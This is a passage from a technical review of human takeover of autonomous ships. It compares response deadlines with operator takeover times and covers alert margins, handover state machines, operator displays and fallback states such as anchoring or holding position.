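| 2018 | The ship enters a state that only the operator can handle | The fallback starts |
| 2020 | The automation detects a potential problem | The automation has to start the fallback |
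| 2021 | Now, in the present conditions | The automation can no longer keep the process safe |
| 2023 | Now, in the present conditions | The automation can no longer reliably predict that it will not need the operator |

The starting point matters because an operator can use only the time after the alert. In the coastal example, the path with the approaching ship lasts 11 minutes, but only three of those are in the state assigned to the operator. The 2018 clock would measure those three minutes, and the 2020 clock would measure all 11. The 2020 figure is correct if the automation raises the alert when it first detects the ship. If the automation raises the alert only when it can no longer handle the situation, the operator has three minutes, not the calculated 11.

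The end point is harder to settle, since the operator may have to act before or after the ship has to start a fallback. In the head-on example, the operator has to turn the ship by minute 11. Suppose the fallback is a full stop, and the ship has to begin slowing down seven minutes before the meeting, at minute 8. Under the 2023 definition, T_DL is 11 minutes, and an operator who needs ten is quick enough. But the ship will have been slowing down for two minutes when that operator is ready, so the handover has failed, though nobody is in danger.

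Suppose the fallback is an emergency turn, which the automation can leave until two minutes before the meeting, at minute 13. The 2020 definition gives a T_DL of 13 minutes, so an operator who needs 12 counts as fast enough. That operator will be ready one minute after the last chance for a normal turn and one minute before the emergency turn begins. This is the more dangerous error, because an operator who will be ready too late to do the job is treated as being in time. Designers can avoid both errors by setting the deadline at the last chance for a normal turn or the start of the fallback, whichever comes first.

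The 2021 paper does not distinguish between the moment when a human has to take control and the moment when the fallback starts. In its text, the automation alerts the operator at least T_DL before a human has to take control, but in its diagram of the automatic controller, the fallback starts when T_DL expires. This works only if designers schedule the fallback to start when the operator's last chance to act ends.

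The definitions also require different things of the automation. For the 2020 version, designers can calculate most of the times in advance and store them with the states. Rødseth and Wennersberg describe T_DL as the time the system can "look ahead", so the automation must keep updating a forecast under way. A forecast can use an approaching ship's actual speed, where a stored value has to assume the fastest ship, but it is also another component that can be wrong.

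### Situations without a deadline

The calculation fails if a path passes through the undetermined region, which contains the situations that the automation may or may not be able to solve. For example, if the automation has to find a way through a group of fishing boats, it may find a safe course within a second, or it may find none and need the operator at once. Nobody can know in advance which will happen, so there is no shortest time to add to the sum. An average would not help, because the deadline has to hold when the search fails.

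One of Fjørtoft and Rødseth's two remedies was to limit how long the automation can search for a solution. If it fails to find a course through the fishing boats within 30 seconds, for example, it calls the operator with a known amount of time left. If 11 minutes were available at the start, the operator would have ten and a half. With this limit, the search counts as an ordinary automation state, and designers may have to add a new operator state after it.

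Such a limit works well when the automation can detect its own failure. It does not help if the automation finds a course within five seconds and the course is wrong. To catch that error, the ship needs a separate check, such as a simple program that calculates the CPA to every boat along the proposed course and rejects the course if any distance is too small. Without this check, the deadline is exact but valid only if every answer the automation accepts is a good one.

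The other remedy is to assign the situation to the operator. The automation may still steer, but the operator has to supervise it and be ready to intervene. This always works in principle, but it gives up the benefit of automation in the conditions where a more capable system might have justified its cost. The operator must also be in place before the ship enters the region, so the automation has to alert the operator while the ship is still at least T_MR away.

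In their conclusions, Fjørtoft and Rødseth also mention the possibility of changing the operation so that the situation does not arise. Rødseth's Busan paper gives the example of timing a voyage through narrow waters to avoid meeting larger ships.

Once designers have dealt with every undetermined situation in one of these ways, the operational envelope contains only states for the automation and states for the operator. Every state then has a definite deadline, and this is what Fjørtoft and Rødseth meant by constrained autonomy.

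### Calculating the last moment to act

The head-on example assumed that avoiding action must start four minutes before the ships meet. In *A Ship Domain-Based Method of Determining Action Distances for Evasive Manoeuvres*, Szlapczynski, Krata and Szlapczynska (2018) used detailed simulations to calculate the last moment at which a stand-on ship, which would normally hold its course, can still avoid a ship that fails to give way. COLREG permits the stand-on ship to act in this case but does not specify when.

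The method surrounds each ship with a *domain*, an area that no other ship should enter. The navigator sets the largest acceptable change of course and reduction of speed. The program then picks a starting time, simulates the manoeuvre, and checks whether either ship enters the other's domain during or after it. It repeats this with other starting times, narrowing the interval until it finds the latest one that keeps both domains clear.

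The result depends heavily on how well the program predicts the ship's own movements. Shipyards measure a new ship's turning circles in calm water with the rudder hard over, and the crew keep the measurements on a poster in the wheelhouse. In heavy seas, such a hard turn could heel the ship dangerously. Szlapczynski and colleagues considered these figures inadequate for planning an ordinary manoeuvre, so they used a simulation that moves the ship in all six ways (three directions and three rotations) and responds to wind and waves. Before searching for a starting time, the program excludes combinations of course and speed that could threaten the ship's stability. With fewer manoeuvres left, the ship may have to start manoeuvring earlier.

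The program models turns accurately but speed reductions more crudely, so a deadline that relies on slowing down would be less trustworthy. It also includes a human reaction time that the user chooses. A designer who took t_A from this program and compared the resulting T_DL with T_MR would count the operator's reaction twice, unless the program's reaction time had been set to zero.

T_DL also depends on the chosen minimum distance between the ships. Earlier methods calculated the last moment to avoid contact, and assumed that the ships could pass with almost no gap. A ship that must keep others out of a large domain has to start manoeuvring sooner, which shortens T_DL. *Ship domain applied to determining distances for collision avoidance manoeuvres* describes a companion method that makes a similar calculation for ships that have to give way.

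Designers also have to decide what to assume about the other ship's behaviour. *Determination of the Last Moment Manoeuvre for Collision Avoidance* (2017) separately considers the later stage of an encounter, when one ship can no longer avoid the collision alone but the two can still avoid it together. Extending the deadline into this stage allows more time to respond, but guarantees that a collision can be avoided only if the other ship cooperates. *Definition of Detection and Reaction Boundaries for Autonomous Marine Vessels* (2022), a thesis from Memorial University in Newfoundland, aims to avoid this dependence by using a validated model of a test vessel to find the last moment at which the ship must begin to manoeuvre, whether or not an oncoming vessel of the same type follows the rules.

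The ship's own software can also affect the response deadline. Simulations by Lighthouse (2023), a Swedish maritime research centre, indicated that a collision-avoidance algorithm's actions depend on its parameter values. If an owner retunes the algorithm for a new route, the deadline calculated with the old settings may no longer apply.

All these studies deal with navigation, and mostly with a single encounter. They supply t_A, one input to the deadline, but do not follow paths through several states or include other functions such as the engine. The Norwegian papers from 2018 to 2023 give the general formulas but do not work out a deadline for any actual ship. Few if any studies carry out the complete calculation with live data and several functions. The idea is plausible, and researchers have simulated its hardest single component, but nobody appears to have shown the whole calculation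 working at sea.

B ZERO uses fixed limits instead. With four minutes reserved for avoiding action, its TCPA limits of 12 and 15 minutes would leave the officer eight or 11 minutes to respond. A limit in minutes, unlike one in miles, gives the same warning time whatever the other ship's speed, provided the radar can detect the ship from far enough away. At a closing speed of 36 knots, 12 minutes corresponds to 7.2 miles, beyond the radar's range in the head-on example.

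### Worst cases and likely cases

That example assumed that the other ship was doing 12 knots. A fast container ship might be doing 24. The two ships would then close at 0.6 miles a minute and meet ten minutes after detection, and T_DL would be six minutes instead of 11. If the other ship were drifting, they would meet 30 minutes after detection, and T_DL would be 26 minutes.

A designer who wants a guarantee has to base the calculation on the fastest ship that could plausibly appear. The calculation then does not require the other ship's intended course, because the ships cannot close faster than their two speeds added together. This bound covers only the time until the ships meet. The four minutes for avoiding action still depend on the other ship not turning the same way at the last moment, and Rødseth and colleagues thought the risk of relying on a probable prediction of another helmsman's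 behaviour might be unacceptably high.

Suppose a designer uses a likely value instead of the worst case, and the ship meets 500 others in a year. Suppose also that in 98 per cent of these encounters the crew would have more than the 20 minutes they need. They could sleep through most nights. In the other ten encounters, they would reach the bridge too late, and the automation would have to start a fallback. The fallback would then be a regular part of operating the ship and would have to work well every time. With a worst-case deadline, the fallback is needed only when something else has already failed, but somebody has to stay within six minutes of the controls in case a fast ship approaches.

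Experience on conventional ships shows that averages can mislead. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners about emergencies in which a junior officer had called them to the bridge. From the master's point of view, this resembles taking over from an autonomous ship, because someone else is running the ship until the call comes. The masters recalled having an average of 10.3 minutes to deal with the most recent emergency and 8.1 minutes in the most stressful one. They typically needed about three minutes to respond, but the longest response time any of them gave was ten minutes, which is more than the average time available in the most stressful cases.

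These figures come from respondents' memories and a small sample, and officers, not automation, decided when to call. Wróbel and colleagues suspected that some officers had called too late when another ship was approaching. An average also cannot serve as T_DL, which has to be the shortest time available. The survey is still a useful order-of-magnitude check, because eight to ten minutes is close to the 11 minutes in the head-on example.

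Automation can also lengthen a short deadline by acting before the operator arrives. Fjørtoft and Rødseth did not settle how it might do this when T_MR is too long for T_DL, and Christensen and colleagues designed their cautious manoeuvres partly to gain time after an alert. If the ship in the head-on example slowed from 12 to 6 knots on detecting the other ship, the two would close at 0.3 miles a minute and T_DL would rise from 11 minutes to 16. The real gain would be smaller because the ship takes time to slow down and responds less well to its rudder at lower speed.

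Even a worst-case deadline cannot cover every event, since a boat without lights or a radar reflector may always appear at close range. The designers therefore have to decide which events are too unlikely to include. Rødseth and Wennersberg require the automation to predict "reliably" that it will not need the operator, but they do not specify a probability. Until somebody does, two manufacturers could calculate quite different deadlines for the same ship and both claim to meet the requirement.

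## How long a human needs to take over

A response deadline of 11 minutes is ample for an operator at a desk but may be too short for one who is asleep. Designers can calculate most of this deadline, T_DL, from speeds and distances. T_MR, which is compared with T_DL, depends on the operator, including where they are and what they are doing when the alert sounds.

### From the alert to the first command

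Fjørtoft and Rødseth start the clock when the automation warns that it needs help, and stop it when the operator is able to give the correct response. Meanwhile the operator has to notice the alert, reach the controls, understand the situation, decide what to do and get a command through to the ship:

T_MR = t_notice + t_reach + t_understand + t_decide + t_act

The last term covers switching to manual control and any delay on the link from shore. Strictly, the takeover time ends before this delay, but a command has no effect until it reaches the ship. Designers therefore have to count the delay once, either here or in t_A, the time reserved for avoiding action.

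Some invented figures show how differently the total can divide up.

| | At a desk in a remote operations centre | Asleep in a cabin |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 5 s | 30 s |
| Reach the controls | 5 s | 3 min |
| Understand the situation | 40 s | 4 min |
| Decide | 15 s | 1 min |
| Switch control and send a command | 5 s | 5 s |
| Total | 70 s | 8 min 35 s |

The operator at the desk spends more than half the takeover time working out what is going on, so moving the desk closer to the controls would save almost no time. Working out the situation may take longer ashore. In the doctoral thesis *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, Lynch expects decisions to become harder because remote operators lack the physical cues they would have on board. A better workstation may make up for some of this. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* reports that one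 with a panoramic display and spatial audio did so.

Researchers obtain such breakdowns by task analysis, which divides a job into steps small enough to ask how each could go wrong. *Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships* applied it to shore operators. *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the operator of a small ferry, who has to watch the screens, spot a danger, notice the alarm, press the takeover button, judge the risk of collision, choose a strategy and steer. Because the operator in this sequence presses the button before judging the risk, a measurement that ends at the button press may miss much of the time T_MR is supposed to include.

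### Where the published figures come from

The Norwegian group has published several estimates of T_MR. The table lists them alongside the times that master mariners gave in the survey by Wróbel and colleagues.

| Source | Situation | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fjørtoft and Rødseth, 2020 | Overseeing the ship | Under 10 s | Experience of conventional shipping |
| | At the controls, or in a remote operations centre, but busy with other tasks | Under 120 s | The same |
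| | Elsewhere, possibly asleep | Under 10 min | The same |
| Rødseth and colleagues, 2021 | Awake | About 1 min | Rough indication |
| | Asleep | About 20 min | Rough indication |
| Rødseth and Wennersberg, 2023 | In a remote operations centre | Under 1 min | Opinion, drawing partly on a car study |
| | Crew asleep on board | 20 min | Example |
| Wróbel and colleagues, 2025 | Master called to the bridge in an emergency | 2.9 min on average, 10 min at most | Masters' own estimates |
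| | Master called on a routine matter | 6.1 min on average, 30 min at most | The same |

Fjørtoft and Rødseth called their figures indicative and expected further research to change them. The figure for a sleeping operator has since doubled. In the earlier head-on example, T_DL was 11 minutes, which is long enough for the crew to sleep under the 2020 figure but too short under the later one.

For an operator who is awake, the estimate has instead fallen, from under two minutes to under one. The only takeover time Rødseth and Wennersberg cite in support comes from a car experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), which indicated that seven seconds may be enough. But a driver is already at the wheel with the road in view, while a remote operator may first have to find out which ship needs attention, where it is and what is near it. Rødseth and Wennersberg acknowledge that gaining an overview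 of a ship is a different process, and that nobody can yet state the exact time needed. One minute is more than eight times the car figure, but they have no measurements from ships to show whether it is enough. They also assume that colleagues in a back office will handle the more complex incidents, so the estimate applies to the simpler ones.

The masters recalled how long they took to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. Wróbel and colleagues did not report separate times for masters who had been in bed and those who had been at a desk, so the three-minute average does not show that 20 minutes is too long for someone who has been asleep.

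These masters also had an officer on the bridge to tell them what was happening, which a crew called by automation would not have. Of the 37 masters who rated their most stressful call, 27 found the officer's handover effective, but only 18 found the bridge's alarms and messages effective. A person taking over from automation has only the alarms and messages, at least at first, and would probably need longer to take over.

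### Twenty seconds or sixty

Experiments can replace some of this guesswork. The most detailed experiment used a simulator of *milliAmpere2*, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. Cheng and colleagues used the experiment to study human error. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reported its wider results.

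The 32 participants were 16 licensed navigators and 16 people who regularly played computer games. Each watched the ferry steer itself across the canal at three knots. When a boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop to let it pass, as its designers intended. This left it in the path of a second boat, which would hit it unless the participant took control. The second boat set off either 20 seconds before it would hit the ferry, from about 50 metres away, or 60 seconds before, from about 150 metres away.

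The researchers also varied the workload and whether participants were warned. Some participants looked after one ferry among fewer than ten boats, and others looked after three ferries among 15 boats. In some sessions the system prompted them to take over, and in others they had to notice the danger themselves. The share of participants who took control before the collision was as follows:

| | 20 s, with warning | 20 s, no warning | 60 s, with or without warning |
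|---|---|---|---|
| One ferry, lighter traffic | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, heavier traffic | 75% | 0% | 100% |

Sixty seconds was always enough to press the button, but 20 seconds was enough only in the easiest conditions. Available time had the strongest effect (p < 0.0001), followed by the warning (p = 0.007) and the workload (p = 0.035). Each percentage represents only a handful of sessions because the researchers spread 32 people over eight combinations of conditions. They also changed the number of ferries and the amount of traffic together, so the results cannot show how much of the difficulty came from the extra ferries.

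Some participants who pressed the button in time still did not have the situation under control. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate only if both boats were still further away than the combined length of boat and ferry, about 15 metres. In their statistical model, 69 per cent of takeovers were adequate when participants had 60 seconds, compared with 20 per cent when they had 20 seconds. Ten sessions ended in a collision before the participant took control, and three more afterwards. Some participants with 60 seconds may simply have waited to see what the ferry would do, so the short distances do not prove that they were unable to act sooner. Even so, the experiment offers little support for treating one minute as the longest time a remote operator could need.

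It also leaves out much of T_MR. The researchers seated participants at the controls, required them to watch the screens, and made sure they could see and hear the warning. An operator who may do other work under constrained autonomy has to notice the alert and get back to the screens first.

Christensen and colleagues cite both the NTNU experiment and first results by Shyshova and colleagues (2024), which suggest that takeovers on highly automated inland vessels may last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. On present evidence, 20 seconds is too short for an operator who is already at the screens. It is unknown how much more than 60 seconds a designer should allow for a large ship, because the operator of a small ferry in a canal has fewer things to check and much shorter distances to judge.

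### Losing the picture

Situational awareness is knowing what is around the ship, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Officers keep this knowledge up to date while steering because every decision requires it. When automation steers, the officer watching it can go for hours without making a decision, and their knowledge may be out of date when one is needed.

Rødseth and Wennersberg argue against having one operator continuously monitor one ship on which almost nothing happens. This is the main reason to think constrained autonomy would reduce human-factor problems.

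But an operator who has been doing something else has no current picture of the situation, so constrained autonomy reserves time to rebuild it. This may well be safer than constant monitoring, because a returning operator knows they have to start from the beginning, while a bored supervisor may wrongly believe they are up to date. Rødseth acknowledged in 2018 that his team had not studied the effect, and the 2023 paper does not report a test either. The canal experiment can't settle the question because all its participants had to keep watching. In a direct test, two groups would use the same automation, with one monitoring it and the other doing unrelated work until the alert. Researchers would then compare how quickly and how well each group took over.

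The canal experiment provides some evidence on whether watching harms performance. Participants monitored the ferries for either five or 30 minutes before the dangerous encounter. Veitch and colleagues found that the longer wait affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Cheng and colleagues found no significant effect on takeover time but a significant one on takeover quality. Once in control, participants who had waited longer were more likely to keep a safe distance from both boats. With 60 seconds available, a third of them did so after 30 minutes and a quarter after five. With 20 seconds, half did so after 30 minutes and none after five. The experiment therefore gives little support to the argument against continuous monitoring, but that argument could still be right, because the groups were small and 30 minutes is a small part of a four-hour watch.

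People woken from deep sleep are often slow and confused. This sleep inertia is usually worst in the first few minutes and can take half an hour to wear off. A master could be on the bridge three minutes after the call and still misjudge a crossing ship. For a sleeping crew, the time needed to understand the situation and decide what to do may matter more to T_MR than the walk from the cabin. None of the ship figures above comes from an experiment in which researchers woke people and tested how well they took control. Until researchers do this, the choice between 10 and 20 minutes is a guess about the conditions in which a mistake is most likely.

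Skills fade over months or years. If automation handles every easy encounter, officers get less practice and face mainly the difficult ones. Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, surveyed 66 seafarers and nautical students about an assistant that recommends how to avoid collisions. Respondents feared over-reliance and loss of skill, especially among junior officers. One wrote, "Junior officers no longer learn to judge traffic situations by their own". These are opinions about a system that only gives advice. Automation that sails the ship alone would leave officers with even less practice.

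The available measurements do not show that experience makes people faster. In the canal, navigators and gamers took over in much the same time (p = 0.99), and the masters' response times barely correlated with their years of experience (−0.007). But steering a small ferry with a joystick takes little seamanship, and the masters were all qualified to command ships. Neither study followed officers who had fallen out of practice, so neither measured how much slower or worse they would become.

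### How many ships per operator?

The MUNIN project planned for each operator to monitor six uncrewed ships from a workstation with six displays, and to call in a team for difficult situations. According to Fjørtoft and Rødseth, the project aimed in part to find out how many vessels one person could manage, but they report no takeover times to justify the number. Rødseth and Wennersberg nevertheless take six as the maximum when they estimate that an operator needs less than a minute. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operation of Autonomous Ships* mentions a higher target of ten ships at once, which it describes as a challenge to human limitations.

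Extra ships affect T_MR even if only one of them needs help. The operator has to identify the ship that is calling, recall how it handles and find the right screen, and may already be busy with another call. If an operator checks six ships in turn for a minute each, their information about the first is five minutes old by the time they finish the last. An operator with several ships can also send a command to the wrong one, a mistake identified in earlier research that Cheng and colleagues reviewed.

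Participants in the canal experiment did worse with three ferries than with one. They all took over in time when they had 60 seconds, which is somewhat encouraging, but none of them had to manage six vessels, the number in MUNIN. Christensen and colleagues wrote that remote operations centres mostly still had one operator for each vessel. They knew of no published demonstration that one person could reliably supervise several in realistic conditions.

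In theory, constrained autonomy could let one operator supervise more ships. If nobody has to watch a ship while T_DL exceeds T_MR, the limit depends on how often ships need an operator and for how long, rather than on how many screens a person can follow. But the more ships an operator has, the larger the T_MR that designers must allow, and the smaller each ship's constrained autonomy domain becomes. The ships then need an operator more often, which uses up some of the operator time that the owner hoped to save.

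### Can anyone measure a maximum?

T_MR is by definition the longest time the operator needs, but surveys and experiments yield averages, or the share of people who met a limit. An average is the wrong value to use for T_MR. If a designer used the masters' average of 2.9 minutes, the bridge could be left empty whenever T_DL was four minutes, even though nine of the 47 masters, almost a fifth, said they needed five minutes in an emergency.

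Using the slowest time in the sample, ten minutes, is better, but a 48th master might take 12. A little arithmetic shows how weak the evidence from a small sample is. Suppose 32 operators each take over once, and all of them manage it within the limit. If the true chance of being late is p, the chance of seeing 32 successes in a row is

(1 − p)³²

The probability of a perfect result is still about 5 per cent when p, the failure rate, is 9 per cent. The result is therefore compatible with a system in which one call in 11 comes to an operator who is too slow. In general, n takeovers without a failure rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3/n. To show that fewer than one operator in a thousand will be late, researchers would need about 3,000 takeovers without a failure.

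The 3,000 response times would also have to come from realistic conditions. Volunteers in a simulator know that something is about to happen. The times that matter are those of an operator at four in the morning, months into the job, after many nights without a call.

No experiment can therefore establish a true maximum. Designers can instead choose a time that operators will exceed with a small, stated probability, and rely on the fallback when they do. Both sides of T_DL > T_MR are then probabilistic, since the automation's forecast can also be wrong. The Norwegian papers set no figure for the operator's side either.

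Designers and owners can also limit some of the longest delays. Many of these probably occur because the operator has slept through the alarm or is at the far end of the ship. The owner can require the operator to stay within a certain distance of the bridge. The automation can also require an acknowledgement at the controls within, say, two minutes and call a second person if none comes. If that person needs at most six minutes, T_MR is eight minutes even if the first operator never wakes up. If each of them fails to respond to one call in 50, both would fail once in 2,500, provided that the failures are independent. They may not be, because a broken alarm circuit could silence both calls. The owner would also have to pay the second person to be on call.

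An acknowledgement does not show whether an operator at the controls has misunderstood what is on the screen. In the canal, the operators in all three collisions after takeover had acknowledged in time. Designers can reduce the delay caused by such misunderstandings by giving each operator fewer ships, or they can end the constrained autonomy domain earlier so that the operator has more time to notice and correct a mistake.

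Better data could come from ships already in service. An owner with 20 ships who held one unannounced drill a week on each would record about 1,000 responses a year and reach the 3,000 in three years. The drills would have to include night calls, and the assessors would have to check what the operator understood as well as when they pressed the button. Recording responses from the chair, the desk and the bunk separately would also let the automation use the T_MR for the operator's current location.

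## How the alert, the handover and the fallback work

Knowing how long an operator needs to take over is useful only if the automation alerts the operator in time, keeps the ship safe until the operator takes over, and has a fallback if no one does. Rødseth and colleagues drew this sequence as a *state machine*, a diagram in which a controller is always in one of a few states and moves to another when a specified event occurs. Their example covers navigation in sheltered water on the voyage between Orkanger and Trondheim, with the operator in a remote operations centre.

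### Four states

| State | Who controls the ship | What starts the next step | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | The operator | The operator hands control to the automation | The automation goes on waiting |
| Automatic navigation | The automation | Traffic becomes too dense, and the automation asks the operator to take over | No request is open yet |
| Transfer of control | The automation, while it waits | The operator takes control, or T_DL runs out | The fallback starts when T_DL runs out |
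| Fallback | The automation, for example by stopping and holding position | The operator takes control | The ship stays in the fallback state |

The third state matters most, because in it the automation keeps steering until somebody else is ready. An abrupt handover can be disastrous. Porathe's *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* gives the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the automation that had been flying it handed control to a relatively inexperienced pilot.

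In the Norwegian example, the request goes out only once traffic is too dense for the automation. It needs to go out at least T_MR before that, as in the earlier case of thickening fog.

Dense traffic is also a bad time to hand over control. Schipper and Hijdra (2025), in *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*, studied inland vessels for the Dutch waterways authority at MARIN, a maritime research institute. They recommend that a routine changeover between the wheelhouse and the shore take place on a stretch without bends, bridges, locks or other traffic. They also recommend that the engines be at zero, the vessel hardly be turning, and an extra lookout be present, because checking the equipment distracts both operators from navigation. A ship that calls for help because of traffic is in nearly the opposite conditions. The distraction does less harm if the ship's automation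 can keep steering safely during the changeover, which is another reason to call early.

Designers also have to decide when the operator has "taken control". If pressing a button is enough, it stops the countdown to the fallback, even if the operator has not yet understood the situation. As the canal experiment in Trondheim showed, that can happen. Christensen and colleagues used a more gradual method on a small research vessel, in which the operator's joystick command blends with the automation's:

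command = (1 − α) × automation + (0.5 + 0.5α) × operator

At first α is zero, so the automation's command still has full weight and the operator's has half. As α rises to one, the automation's weight falls to zero and the operator gains full control. If the signal fails during the handover, the vessel returns to automatic steering. This protects against a broken link, but not against an operator who steers the wrong way.

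### When to raise the alert

The slowest operator is in time only if T_DL is at least as long as T_MR when the alert sounds. Waiting until the two are equal leaves nothing for error, however. The forecast may be too optimistic, the automation may recalculate it only once a minute, and the alert may take a few seconds to reach the shore. Designers can cover these errors with a margin, m, and have the automation raise the alert as soon as

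T_DL ≤ T_MR + m.

Rødseth and colleagues do not specify a margin. A larger margin reduces the risk of calling the operator too late, but produces more calls about dangers that would have gone away by themselves.

In an invented example, a ship's radar reliably detects others at 12 miles, twice the range in the earlier head-on example. Another ship approaches head-on, and the two close at 0.4 miles a minute, so they would meet in 30 minutes. Avoiding action has to start four minutes before that, so T_DL is 26 minutes on detection. The operator needs up to ten minutes. With a two-minute margin, the alert sounds when T_DL falls to 12 minutes, which is 14 minutes after detection.

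In those 14 minutes the other ship may change course. Suppose that 5 per cent of the ships still on a collision course turn away each minute. About 26 in 100 such encounters would then still need the operator at the deadline. Suppose also that the forecast of T_DL can be wrong by up to five minutes either way, with all errors in that range equally likely. The results are roughly as follows.

| Margin | Calls per 100 encounters | Unnecessary calls | Necessary calls that come too late for the slowest operator |
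|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 44 | 18 | 13 |
| 2 min | 49 | 22 | 8 |
| 5 min | 57 | 31 | 0 |
| 10 min | 74 | 47 | 0 |

Raising the margin from zero to five minutes eliminates all the late calls but adds 13 unnecessary ones. Raising it further interrupts the operator more often without adding protection. The margin should therefore match the largest plausible forecast error, and the best way to reduce both late and unnecessary calls is to improve the forecast. For example, if the error never exceeded two minutes, a two-minute margin would be enough.

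The six-mile radar gives the automation 11 minutes of warning, and the operator needs ten, so the automation has to call the operator about nearly every ship that appears. Sensors with a longer range give it time to check whether a call is needed.

Unnecessary calls interrupt people and also lead them to stop taking calls seriously. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, recounts what happened on the cruise ship *Viking Sky* off Norway in March 2019. Between five and nine in the morning, the ship's diesel generators registered 18 alarms for low lubricating oil. The crew in the engine control room acknowledged each alarm, each cleared within seconds, and the ship sailed on into a storm. Early that afternoon the generators shut down, and the ship lost all propulsion with 1,373 people aboard. Porathe wrote before the final accident report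 and relied on interim findings, which pointed to too little oil in the generators. If so, the morning alarms were correct early warnings, but they looked the same as false alarms because they cleared within seconds.

A two-stage alert could reduce this problem. The operator would be asked to look at the situation at the first stage and required to take over at the second, much as the B ZERO list separates "assess" from "take over". When the crew is asleep on board, even the first stage means waking someone, so the two stages help mainly when the operator is awake.

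To apply the rule, the automation also needs the current value of T_MR. Porathe proposes *operator readiness levels*, which indicate how quickly the person on duty can be expected to respond. An operator in a remote operations centre might watch one ship through a narrow passage and later look after six on the open ocean. T_MR is higher during the second task, so each ship has to alert the operator earlier.

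### What the operator has to see

An operator who has spent the last hour attending to another ship needs to understand the situation quickly. Porathe designed a "quickly getting into the loop" display, a window that opens automatically when the alert sounds. It should show the present situation without superfluous detail, the automation's interpretation of it and planned action, and simple ways to overrule the automation. A timer counts down to when the automation will act alone. The display is meant for decisions between one and ten minutes ahead. Porathe thought operators should not have to make split-second decisions and the automation must take full responsibility for those.

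His 2023 paper includes a sketch of such a screen. An icon shows a ship on the port bow as it would look from the bridge, and a short text explains that this ship should give way. The border is orange, which marks the alert as a warning that requires no manual action yet. Red pie charts count down to the manoeuvre the automation has planned, a round turn to starboard. The screen also shows the weather, the visibility and alternative manoeuvres that the operator can choose with a click.

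Porathe has operators use clicks partly because he doubts that they will keep the skill to handle a ship directly from a remote station. He suggests that they set a heading and speed, or drag points along the ship's route, and keep a joystick for emergencies. Operators can also approve or reject a finished plan faster than they can make one, but when hurried they may accept the first suggestion without checking it.

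A collision warning usually has one obvious cause, but a fault inside the ship can show up at any of several hundred sensors. Designers can arrange the status indicators as a tree, in which each group takes the worst value among its members and passes it up to the next level, together with the cause. If one cooling pump is red and everything else in the engine room is green, the indicators for the engine and the whole ship both turn red and show the pump as the cause. An average would hide the fault among the healthy readings. If two faults are red at once, the top level needs to list both, preferably with the shorter deadline first. If the top level didn't show the cause, the operator would have to search the lower levels for it while T_DL was running out.

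All these displays depend on the automation diagnosing the problem correctly. Porathe accepts that a wrong diagnosis would fill the display with irrelevant information and waste the operator's time. Asplund and Ulfvengren (2022), in *Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems*, argue that the diagnosis will often be wrong in the worst emergencies. They reason that if an autonomous ship cannot bring itself to a safe state, its engineers must have overlooked the danger or misunderstood its consequences, so they cannot have designed a suitable screen for it. This argument is weaker for handovers the designers planned, such as one for dense traffic, but it is still a good reason to keep the plain radar and camera pictures within easy reach.

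There is little evidence of how well such displays work. The 2021 design was a desk study, because the pandemic prevented interviews and tests with users. Christensen and colleagues later observed operators in five short handovers and found that they wanted the screen to show at all times who was in control. The operators disliked looking back and forth between the map and the camera picture, and asked for the hazard, its distance and the ship's path to appear on the camera picture. Long explanations hindered them under time pressure. Five sessions with a single scenario are enough to improve a design, but not to measure how many seconds a better display would cut from T_MR.

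### If nobody answers

Cars with conditional automation drive themselves in some conditions and rely on the driver to take over on request. The human-factors researchers Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan criticised the SAE's definition of this automation for not stating what the vehicle does if the driver fails to respond. A driver may be asleep, ill or too slow, and a design that assumes a response doesn't cover these cases.

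The four-state machine addresses this criticism because the fallback starts when T_DL runs out, without anyone's permission. Porathe reaches the same view from the operator's side, arguing that the automation should never give up control to someone who is unprepared and, since some calls will go unanswered, must be able to find a solution alone. How well this works depends on the fallback state that the ship can reach.

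| Fallback | What it requires | What can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on along the planned track | Clear water and no traffic nearby | Another ship or the coast comes too close |
| Stop and drift | Room to drift | The ship drifts ashore or into traffic |
| Hold position with propellers and thrusters | Power and a reliable position | Fuel or battery runs low, or equipment fails |
| Anchor | Shallow enough water, ground that holds and working anchor gear | The anchor drags |

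Porathe argues that the choice of fallback should depend on where the ship is. In mid-ocean, with no other vessel within 30 miles, it could carry on for a while. In a busy lane of the English Channel, it could check for ships coming up on its starboard quarter, leave the lane, then hold position or anchor while it broadcasts a radio warning and shows the proper signals. An emergency stop in the middle of the lane would be simpler to program but more dangerous.

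None of these states is fully safe. Rødseth and colleagues chose the older term "minimum risk condition" for this reason, and gave the example of a ship at sea with its engine stopped. Stopping removes the danger from the ship's own speed, but the ship can no longer move out of the way. The crew of *Viking Sky* dropped both anchors, but the ship kept drifting and came within ten minutes and one ship's length of grounding before the engineers restarted the generators.

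That case also shows how a fallback for one function can endanger the whole ship. The automation shut the generators down to protect them from damage. Porathe points out that they were at risk but not about to break down within seconds, and that sheltered water was only half an hour away. He would have given the crew a button to defer the shutdown. A button is not enough on a ship without a crew, because the call to the shore might go unanswered. The designers would have to decide in advance that the ship keeps its generators running near a dangerous coast, even if this damages them.

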